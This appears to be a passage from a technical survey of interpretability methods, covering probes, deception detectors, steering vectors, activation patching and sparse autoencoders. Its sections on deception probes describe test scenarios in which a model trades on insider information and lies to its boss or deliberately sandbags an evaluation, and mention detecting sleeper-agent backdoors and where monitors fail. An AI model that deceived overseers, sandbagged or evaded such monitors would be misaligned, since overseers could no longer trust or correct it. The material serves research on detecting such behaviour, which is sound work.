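The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP could have reached its score almost entirely by memorising. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. The control task also changed how ELMo's layers compare, because the first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but had lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be more accurate because it makes the word easier to identify.

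Selectivity does not show whether the network uses the information. For that, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information and watched what happened to the model's word predictions. Removing a probe's direction w from an activation takes one formula, which Barez and colleagues give as:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

After removing one probe's direction from the activations, the procedure fits a new probe, since the concept may still be readable from what is left. It removes that probe's direction too, and repeats. If the model's predictions get worse, the model was probably using something that the procedure removed. Elazar and colleagues studied properties such as part of speech in BERT and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the model's predictions.

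Removing a concept can also mislead, as the two-number example shows. Removing (1, −1) from h leaves (n + c/2, n + c/2). The perfect probe can no longer read c, but c/2 remains in both coordinates. A second probe would find it along (1, 1), and removing that direction too leaves (0, 0), which destroys n as well. If the network had been using n and ignoring c, its behaviour would change and the change would be wrongly attributed to c. Removing the writing direction (1, 0) instead leaves (0, n). That erases c completely, but it also deletes n from the first coordinate, whereas the activation without the concept would be (n, n). A concept the network uses can also look unused, because a backup copy elsewhere can keep behaviour unchanged.

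Finally, the labels may track something other than the intended concept. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recounts two cases with probes for true and false statements. One set of probes misclassified negated versions of statements from their own training data. Another set caught most falsehoods but raised many false alarms, and seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

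### Probes for deception

A probe for deception would be valuable because a model that deceives well produces text that looks honest. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intention to deceive rather than false statements. As Natarajan and colleagues describe the method, the training data consists of simple facts presented as the model's own replies. Each reply appears once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic probe learns to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the reply. Training excludes the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the finished statement is true.

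This probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on test sets very different from its training data. In the insider-trading test, a model acting as a trading bot can trade on a tip against company policy, and its boss then asks whether it had inside information. In the sandbagging test, a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. But the probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Google's Gemma 2 9B and ten test sets. They then trained probes with other pairs of instructions, each aimed at one kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure.

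| Test set | AUROC, original instructions | AUROC, best specialised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (explicit instructions to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

On the "known facts" part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the original probe did worse than guessing. Some of the drop from the 2025 scores may come from the change of model, since each model writes its own test responses. The last column gives an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best instructions for each test set after seeing the results. The best single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721.

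Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of training facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, the instructions explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that there are several kinds of deception, and that organisations should train probes for the kinds that worry them most.

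They also trained a separate probe on 80% of each test set and tested it on the rest. These probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations contain enough information to separate the two groups, and the original probe was reading the wrong direction. It is less clear that the near-perfect probes were reading deception, because honest and deceptive responses in one dataset may also differ in topic, length or tone, and a probe trained on that dataset could use any of these differences.

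Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied why such probes fail on new data. A probe they trained on role-play scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.874 on one insider-trading set, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then reduced the activations to 100 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. Probes trained within these directions on the test sets' own data scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the directions had kept the relevant information.

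Next, Yoo and Skapars searched for a small group of components that would let a probe trained only on role-play transfer to other datasets. Groups of about 8 to 15 raised the score from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not help. The search used labels from the test sets, which a real monitor would not have. In a version without those labels, a language model described each component from its most extreme examples and judged whether it would generalise. The 19 components it rated highest gave scores of 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars did not remove these components to see whether the model's behaviour changed, so the descriptions are plausible but rest only on correlations.

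### What counts as deception

All these scores depend on the labels being right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labels for deception are often wrong. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. Labelling a response as strategic deception therefore requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

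A model may make a false statement by reflex, without trying to make anyone believe it. For example, a model may have been trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. To tell whether a model is trying to influence what the other party believes, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether its behaviour depends on what that party seems to believe.

A model may also be role-playing. In one MASK scenario, the US president asks the model, cast as a secret service agent, about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a short piece of fiction describing the agent's posture and steady voice. MASK would count this answer as dishonest, but an author who writes a lying character isn't deceiving the reader. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use. The larger and newer models rated most of them as unconvincing, and Gemini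 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher as the likely author.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it continued to identify as Qwen even when asked to stop role-playing. They suggest it may be more accurate to call Gemini mistaken than dishonest.

Labels based on the model's written reasoning avoid some of this ambiguity when the reasoning states a plan to deceive. But they mark deception as honest when the reasoning doesn't mention it, which is when a probe would be most useful.

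These objections apply to the training data too, since the 2025 probe was trained on activations from a model instructed to pretend. They also make low scores harder to interpret. The 0.374 on MASK could mean that the probe missed real lies, that it correctly left role-play unflagged, or both. Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody has enough trustworthy examples to find out whether such probes fail on strategic deception.

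### What a well-run probe establishes

A well-run probe shows that a linear classifier can recover particular labels with a stated accuracy from a given layer of a given model, on inputs like those in the test set. This result is informative about the trained network only if the probe clearly outperforms the same probe on randomly initialised copies of the network and scores much lower on a control task. Researchers also need to test the probe on data from a different source before describing it as detecting "deception" rather than just the labels of one dataset. Low accuracy does not show that the concept is absent.

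That is enough for several practical purposes. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for comparing layers, checking whether a model encodes sensitive information, and picking out cases for closer study, but not for judging whether a model is safe. A monitor needs only a reliable correlation, and running it takes little compute because each check is a single projection. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has added probes to production versions of Gemini.

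Even an excellent detector may reveal little about how a model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector used the difference between mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues think this is because the trigger changes the activations so much that many different directions would reveal it. If so, the score is good evidence that the detector works on these models, but weak evidence that they represent danger along a specific direction.

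## Changing behaviour along a concept direction

A probe can show that a number computed from the activations rises and falls with a concept. Researchers test whether that number affects the model's output by changing it during a run and measuring the result.

### Adding and removing a direction

Let v be a direction of length 1 and h an activation. Steering adds a multiple of v:

h̃ = h + αv

The projection v·h rises by α, and everything perpendicular to v stays the same. Erasure removes the component along v, as in amnesic probing. Because v has length 1, the formula simplifies to

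h̃ = h − (v·h)v

With h = (3, 1) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the projection of h onto v is 3. Steering with α = 2 gives (4.6, 2.2), whose projection is 5, and erasure gives (0.6, −0.8), whose projection is 0.

Steering tests whether adding more of v is enough to produce a behaviour, whereas erasure tests whether the behaviour depends on v. Erasure is harder to do correctly, partly because zero isn't always a neutral value. If the projection onto a French direction averages 9 on French text and 4 on English text, 0 is typical of neither, so setting the projection to 4 is a better test. Also, if a concept is erased at only one token position, later attention layers can copy it back from other positions.

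Erasing v on every run amounts to editing the parameters. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, then

W(h − (v·h)v) = (W − Wvvᵀ)h

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses this equivalence to connect interventions on activations with methods that edit a model's stored facts.

### Choosing a direction and a strength

The most common choice of v is the difference of means. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used questions with two answers, labelled A and B, only one of which shows the trait. They recorded the residual stream at the letter of each answer, subtracted one activation from the other and averaged the differences over many questions. They also randomised which letter showed the trait, so that v would not simply represent "A rather than B". Other choices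 include a probe's direction, a vector trained to make the desired text more likely, and an entry from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

Researchers usually find the best layer by trying all of them on validation data, and they choose α in a similar way. If α is too small, the behaviour doesn't change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. A fair evaluation therefore measures the target behaviour, the fluency of the text and side effects such as ignoring the user's request. It also uses different prompts from those used to choose α.

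*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods in this way on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, at two layers each. It took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from existing labels for SAE features. The methods that need training data had 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The steered model then answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 steering strengths. The answers to five of the instructions determined the best strength, and the answers to the other five determined the score.

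An AI judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which is 0 if any of them is 0. A good answer that never mentions the bridge therefore scores 0, as does incoherent text about the bridge. The benchmark also measured how well each method detects the concept in existing text.

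| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, controlled the output far better than the other methods. With every steering method, increasing α made the model worse at following instructions.

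The table also shows that how well a method detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers. The probe and the difference of means detect concepts about equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. This fits the earlier point that the best direction for reading a concept need not be the one along which the network writes it. Choosing SAE features with the training data greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

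A direction can also get a low steering score because its label is wrong. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced labels written by a language model with topic tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched features to tags by how consistently each feature was active on posts with that tag, and kept the 50 best matches. On several sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

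Part of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the new labels. Comparing the new SAE scores with a LoRA score from the old concepts therefore overstates how well SAEs perform relative to LoRA. The choice of steering strength is unlikely to explain the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose it separately for each concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the one selection step that measured a feature's effect on the output, performance fell only modestly, so features selected purely by correlation usually had the matching effect.

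### One direction for monitoring and steering

Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits. A researcher can monitor a trait by computing v·h while the model runs normally, or change it by adding αv. In related work on several open models, Anthropic describes an "Assistant Axis", a direction associated with helpful, professional characters. Activity along this axis can help show whether a model has drifted from its usual role into another character.

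A direction that works for both monitoring and steering has more support than one that works for only one of them. Monitoring shows that activations vary along v in ordinary runs, and steering shows that later layers respond to changes along v. But these facts could still be unrelated, because one part of v might carry the information while another produces the effect. This is the case in Makelov and colleagues' example of a dormant pathway, described below.

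### Averages can hide failures

Tan and colleagues studied 40 datasets of traits and opinions with the chat models Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they multiplied the steering vector by seven values from −1.5 to 1.5, measured how much more the model favoured the answer showing the trait at each value, and fitted a line to the results. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended on that question.

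The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In some, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. An average can hide this, since slopes of 2 on half the questions and −1 on the rest average 0.5.

Some of the variation came from the format of the answers. A vector might work much better when the answer showing the trait was B than when it was A, or better for "Yes" than for "No". The training data was already balanced, so further balancing could not remove this bias, and the letter that worked better differed between datasets. Much of the success of a vector for a personality trait could therefore come from the layout of the question.

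Transfer to new prompts was better. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, then applied the original vectors. Datasets that had been easy to steer mostly stayed easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the vectors transferred less well when the new prompt had already changed the model's behaviour. This matters because people often want to steer a model towards things it does not normally do.

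It may be possible to predict when steering will fail. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors are more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of activations point in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples form clearly separate groups. Similar directions matter because the average of very different ones may not match any individual pair. For example, if one pair has the difference (2, 0) and another has (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), which points in a different direction from both.

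### From control to representation

Suppose that adding v makes a model's film reviews more positive. The claim that the model represents sentiment as v needs several more facts:

- In ordinary runs, the activations vary along v when sentiment varies.
- Later layers respond to variation of that natural size.
- v does not also carry other concepts, such as topic.
- No very different direction passes the same tests.

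Without these facts, v is a way to control the model's behaviour, but nobody has shown that it is an internal variable, a quantity that the model itself computes and uses. Changing behaviour with v tells us little about how the model normally produces that behaviour.

Concept directions often mix concepts because contrasting examples rarely differ in only one respect. For example, the positive reviews might all be about comedies. A steering score may not reveal the mixture, since a judge who rates only sentiment will not mark down reviews for all being about comedies.

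Large additions can create activations that no text would produce. AxBench sets α to a multiple of the largest value seen in its data, so even a multiple of 1 is a big change. A researcher can check whether an addition is too large by comparing v·h + α with the range of v·h on ordinary text. If steering works only outside that range, the result shows how the network responds to unusual activations, which may have little to do with how it normally handles sentiment.

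Other vectors may also work just as well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approximate the effect of a small addition on the model's output scores o as

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation. If some direction v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first coordinate, (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer identically.

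The argument is limited because J is different for every prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no direction that leaves all later components unaffected. Exact equivalence across all prompts therefore remains unproven, although many directions may have effects too small to notice.

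Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested five traits, including sentiment and truthfulness, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They compared outputs using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to v changed the results by an average of only 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. But this is weak evidence that a different vector works as well as v, because v is still part of the sum and may produce the whole effect.

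In a more informative test, they compared the difference of means with the direction along which the activations varied most. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions, yet d stayed below 0.27 for every trait and model. For sentiment in Llama, the angle between them was about 123 degrees and d was 0.19. However, two vectors also have similar effects when both effects are small, so the comparison is convincing only where both clearly change the output relative to an unsteered run.

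Several tests would help show whether a vector that controls a behaviour also represents the concept. The vector should work on new kinds of text and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. It should have an effect at strengths that occur in the model's normal activations, and erasing it should weaken the behaviour. Its effect should combine predictably with other interventions. For example, if sentiment and French are separate variables, adding both vectors should produce positive reviews in French, with each effect about as strong as it is alone. Correctly predicting such results beforehand gives much better evidence than finding a vector that works and then naming it.

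### Success through a dormant pathway

Even natural values can mislead. Instead of choosing α, a researcher can take the projection from another run. If h_A and h_B are activations from runs on texts A and B, patching from A into B along v gives

h̃_B = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Subspace patching is a version of activation patching that replaces an activation's projection onto one direction instead of a component's whole activation. It seems safer than steering because the new projection comes from a real run. However, Makelov and colleagues show that it can produce the expected change in behaviour even when the model does not normally use that direction for the behaviour.

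Their example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The signal passes through h₃. Changing h₁ has no effect on the output, so h₁ is disconnected. The value h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Now take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores h₃ entirely, and patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

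(1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and y = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The output is the same as it would have been for x = 5. The disconnected value h₁ determines the size of the change, and the dormant value h₂ carries it to the output. Patching either one alone does not change the output.

This direction also passes the simpler tests. The activation's projection onto v is x/√2, so it monitors x perfectly. Adding αv raises the output by √2α, so v steers the output perfectly. Erasing v reduces the output to 0 for every input. But in ordinary runs, none of the signal reaches the output through h₁ or h₂.

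Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a text that names Mary and John, names John again as the person giving a drink, and stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that later heads use that position to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

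Makelov and colleagues used optimisation to search both the MLP's hidden neurons and the residual stream for a direction that, when patched, would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again. In the MLP, this is the part that the last matrix maps to zero. That matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the MLP's output. In the residual stream, it is the part that does not affect three attention heads largely responsible for the model's behaviour on this task.

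| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, direction found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

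A reduction above 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The residual stream direction still works when its disconnected part is removed, but the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Patching the entire MLP even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP has learned.

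Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. A related effect may explain why researchers can change a model's facts by editing layers where those facts do not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which every earlier contribution to a position must pass through, and confirming the result by finding which components write to the direction and which read from it.

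### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the optimisation method. They argue that these directions reflect how networks distribute information, and that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations.

Their main example is the same three-number network. The direction (0, 0, 1) picks out h₃, the real pathway. Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Subtracting that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so under the test, the real pathway would count as an illusion.

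That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. The patching formula assumes a vector of length 1, and when the remainder is rescaled to that length, it produces the full change from 1 to 5. The remainder of the illusory direction produces the same change, because both remainders equal (0, 2, 1)/√5 after rescaling. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the reply's broader point. In GPT-2, the test does distinguish the MLP direction from the residual stream direction.

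Whether h₃ counts as the pathway also depends on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation of the three hidden values can put the illusory direction in the role of h₃. They answer that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and that there is good evidence that different components do different jobs.

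The two teams agree on much of the data. Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search and also found that the MLP direction had the intended effect in about 4% of cases, compared with 70% for the residual stream. They conclude that the search failed in the MLP, and object to the measure that makes it look successful. If the right name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the wrong name taking the rest, that would count as a reduction of about 50%, though the model would still predict the right name. But GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction from there leaves odds of about 6 to 1, a large shift for one component.

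The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed the model's answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Such a direction may only insert one answer, so it isn't a plausible account of how the model stores locations. Finding that it is illusory therefore provides little evidence about directions that work on new facts.

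## Rebuilding activations from a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from a network's activations alone, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers try to name the directions afterwards, whereas in probing and steering they choose a concept first.

The method became popular because of polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Its first example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition causes this, the network's real features are directions spread over many neurons, and an SAE might recover them.

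### How a sparse autoencoder works

For example, the small transformer's residual stream has 768 numbers at each position, and an SAE for it could have 24,576 dictionary entries. Each entry is a direction dᵢ of length 1. The language model stays fixed throughout.

1. The encoder turns the activation x into one number per entry: z = ReLU(Wx + b). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
2. The result, z, is the sparse code. After training, perhaps 50 of its 24,576 numbers are above zero.
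3. The decoder adds up the active entries, each multiplied by its number, plus a constant vector c: x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c.
4. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make the following loss as small as possible on average over a very large number of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. Suppose a tiny dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (4, 3). There are two exact ways to rebuild it:

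(4, 3) = 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ

(4, 3) = 5 × (0.8, 0.6), with a penalty of 5λ

The description with one entry has a smaller penalty. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could double the length of every direction and halve every code, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The penalty makes the SAE systematically underestimate how strong its features are. If only the third entry is active, with strength z, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the strength is 4.8 instead of 5. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this in 2024 with a "TopK" SAE, which has no penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in the code. In the example, projecting (4, 3) onto the three directions gives 4, 3 and 5. With k = 1, the SAE keeps the 5 and rebuilds the activation exactly.

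Each entry has two vectors, a row of W that detects the feature and a direction dᵢ that adds it back. These correspond to the reading and writing directions of a concept, which can differ.

### Transcoders

An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, so it describes what is present at one point in the network but not any step of the computation. A transcoder has the same three parts, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It can then replace the MLP, and each dictionary entry links something it detects in the residual stream to something it adds to the stream.

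A cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used in 2025, covers all the layers together. In the small transformer, an entry in layer 1 would read the stream there and contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a separate direction for each, while an entry in layer 4 would contribute only to layer 4. The predicted output for layer 3 is a sum over the entries in layers 1 to 3. Networks often build up one feature over several layers, and separate transcoders would list it again in each layer. Listing it once shortens attribution graphs, the diagrams researchers use to trace a behaviour through the model.

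Transcoders replace only the MLPs and leave attention unchanged. They can also match an MLP's output without computing it the same way. For example, suppose two numbers in the residual stream are always equal in the training text, and the MLP uses one of them. A transcoder that uses the other makes no errors until it is run on text where the two differ.

### How good is the reconstruction?

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

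FVE = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. Suppose there are four activations: (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Their average is (0, 0), and each has a squared distance of 101 from it, for a total of 404. Now suppose an autoencoder gets the first number exactly right and always returns 0 for the second. Its squared error is 1 each time, for a total of 4, so

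FVE = 1 − 4/404 ≈ 0.99

The score is close to perfect even though everything in the second coordinate is gone. If later layers depend on that coordinate, the model will fail badly.

Researchers therefore also use a stricter test. They run the language model on ordinary text, replace x with x̂ at one layer, run the later layers as usual, and measure how much worse the predictions get. They usually measure prediction error, or loss, as the average of −log(probability given to the actual next token).

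How bad an increase in loss looks depends heavily on the scale. Suppose the loss is 2.5 normally, 2.7 with the reconstruction, and 10 when the activation is replaced with zeros. One common score, "loss recovered", uses the zeros as its baseline, which gives (10 − 2.7) / (10 − 2.5) ≈ 97%. Deleting a whole layer's activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

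"Pretraining compute recovered" compares the damaged model with a weaker undamaged one. It asks how much computation it would take to train a model with a loss of 2.7, as a share of what the original took. Suppose that for models of this kind

loss = 2 + 0.5 / c^0.15

where c is the share of the original's training compute. At c = 1 the loss is 2.5, and at c ≈ 0.11 it is 2.7. The dictionary that recovered 97% of the loss has recovered 11% of the compute.

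Gao and colleagues reported this measure for an SAE with 16 million entries trained on GPT-4. With the SAE's reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. This result from one dictionary in 2024 is weak evidence about the best SAEs today, but it changed many people's view of the method. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting a leading SAE usually reduces a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. That estimate is for an SAE at a single layer, but studying circuits of SAE features requires inserting SAEs at several layers.

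Gao agreed in a reply to the post and called the baseline of zeros misleading. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also agreed but pointed out that the right curve relating loss to compute is usually hard to find. He uses the plain change in loss.

The 10% figure for GPT-4 measures equivalent compute, not the share of the model's features that the SAE captured. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a small error is equivalent to losing most of the compute. The increase in loss doesn't measure the share of features captured either. Bushnaq points out that a dictionary that missed half of a model's features, or even nine tenths, might still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

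### Do the entries have readable meanings?

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the dictionary's entries have meanings people can read, or that they are the units the network uses. Discussions of SAEs often conflate these two claims with the claim that the reconstruction is accurate, although each needs different evidence.

A dictionary with millions of entries is too large to label by hand, so a language model writes a label for each entry, such as "French recipes", based on passages that activate it. A second model receives the label along with new passages and predicts which of them activate the entry. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the label's score. Many SAE entries score well, which is the main evidence that dictionaries are readable.

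The size of the dictionary partly determines whether an entry has a simple label. A small dictionary may have an entry for French text in general. A larger one, trained on the same activations, may have separate entries for French recipes, French contracts and French dialogue, which is called feature splitting. Every label might be accurate, but the researcher's choice of size determines whether "French" appears in the list.

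Absorption is a worse problem, because it makes labels wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Let f be the direction for French and r a perpendicular direction for recipes, both of length 1, and suppose that in the training data recipes occur only in French. An ordinary French text has the activation f, and a French recipe has f + r. A dictionary containing f and r would need both entries for a recipe:

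f + r = 1 × f + 1 × r, with a penalty of 2λ

A dictionary containing f and the blend m = (f + r)/√2 would need only one:

f + r = √2 × m, with a penalty of about 1.41λ

Both dictionaries rebuild everything exactly, but training leads to the second because it uses fewer active entries. The entry that people will label "French" then fails to activate on French recipes. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with entries for the first letter of a word. An entry that seemed to detect words beginning with S failed to activate on "short" because an entry for that word activated instead. Anyone using the French entry to monitor for French would miss the recipes, and neither the reconstruction score nor the list of strongest examples would reveal the gap.

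In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin argues that SAEs "consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity" even when they reconstruct activations well. He thinks this is because networks store features and information about how they combine in the same activations, and a plain sum of dictionary entries can't express that information.

Labels may also score highly even when the network has learned nothing. In a 2025 study that Méloux and colleagues cite, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random parameters. The automated labels scored about as well as those for trained transformers, and other common quality scores were also similar.

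One possible reason is that the words in text are already sparse and recognisable, and a random network largely preserves that structure. An entry that activates on a single word is easy to label whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers may create or amplify such structure themselves. They don't conclude that trained networks have no real features. Some entries clearly reflect learned computation, but an average label score doesn't show which ones or how many.

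Defenders of SAEs make a good point that some failures belong to the labels and not to the entries. The best recent evidence is Jørgensen and Hansen's 2026 result that SAE features steer much better when they are matched to topic tags written by people. In his exchange with Bushnaq, Gao proposed a higher standard for labels, which would judge an SAE both by how well it reconstructs activations and by whether someone can give necessary and sufficient conditions for each entry to activate. A "French" entry with an absorbed exception would fail, since being French would no longer be sufficient to activate it.

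### Are the entries the network's own units?

If an SAE discovers units that exist in the network, training it twice should produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training SAEs on the same activations with different random starting values and matching their features. For an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both dictionaries. They found similar disagreement in three language models and with several types of SAE. TopK SAEs varied more from run to run than SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty.

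This could happen even if the features are real units. Suppose the network has 400,000 features and each SAE has room for a random 131,000 of them. Two dictionaries would then share only about 33% of their entries, even though every entry was genuine. If so, a bigger dictionary should keep the entries of a smaller one and add to them. But bigger dictionaries also replace broad entries with narrow ones, and this feature splitting is evidence against the explanation.

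Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete, universal list of the features a model uses. Even if more stable training produced identical dictionaries, both could misrepresent French recipes, because the penalty that causes absorption is the same in every run.

### Are they more useful than a probe?

Some researchers instead ask whether SAEs help with practical tasks. If a dictionary contained the model's own concepts, a classifier built from a few of its entries should do well, especially when labelled examples are scarce or the test data differ from the training data.

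Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) checked this on 113 classification datasets. They compared classifiers that use SAE entries with ordinary ones that use the raw activations, when data was scarce, classes were very unequal in size, labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. SAE classifiers did better on some datasets. In a more useful comparison, the researchers picked whichever method did best on validation data, once from ordinary methods alone and once with SAE classifiers added. Adding SAE classifiers brought no consistent improvement. The researchers also looked at tasks where SAEs had seemed promising, such as spotting mistakes in a dataset, and got similar results from simpler methods.

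Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported very similar results in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised in ways the training data didn't cover. A linear probe on the raw activations was close to perfect. The best single SAE entry couldn't fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. An SAE trained on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team made SAE research a lower priority as a result.

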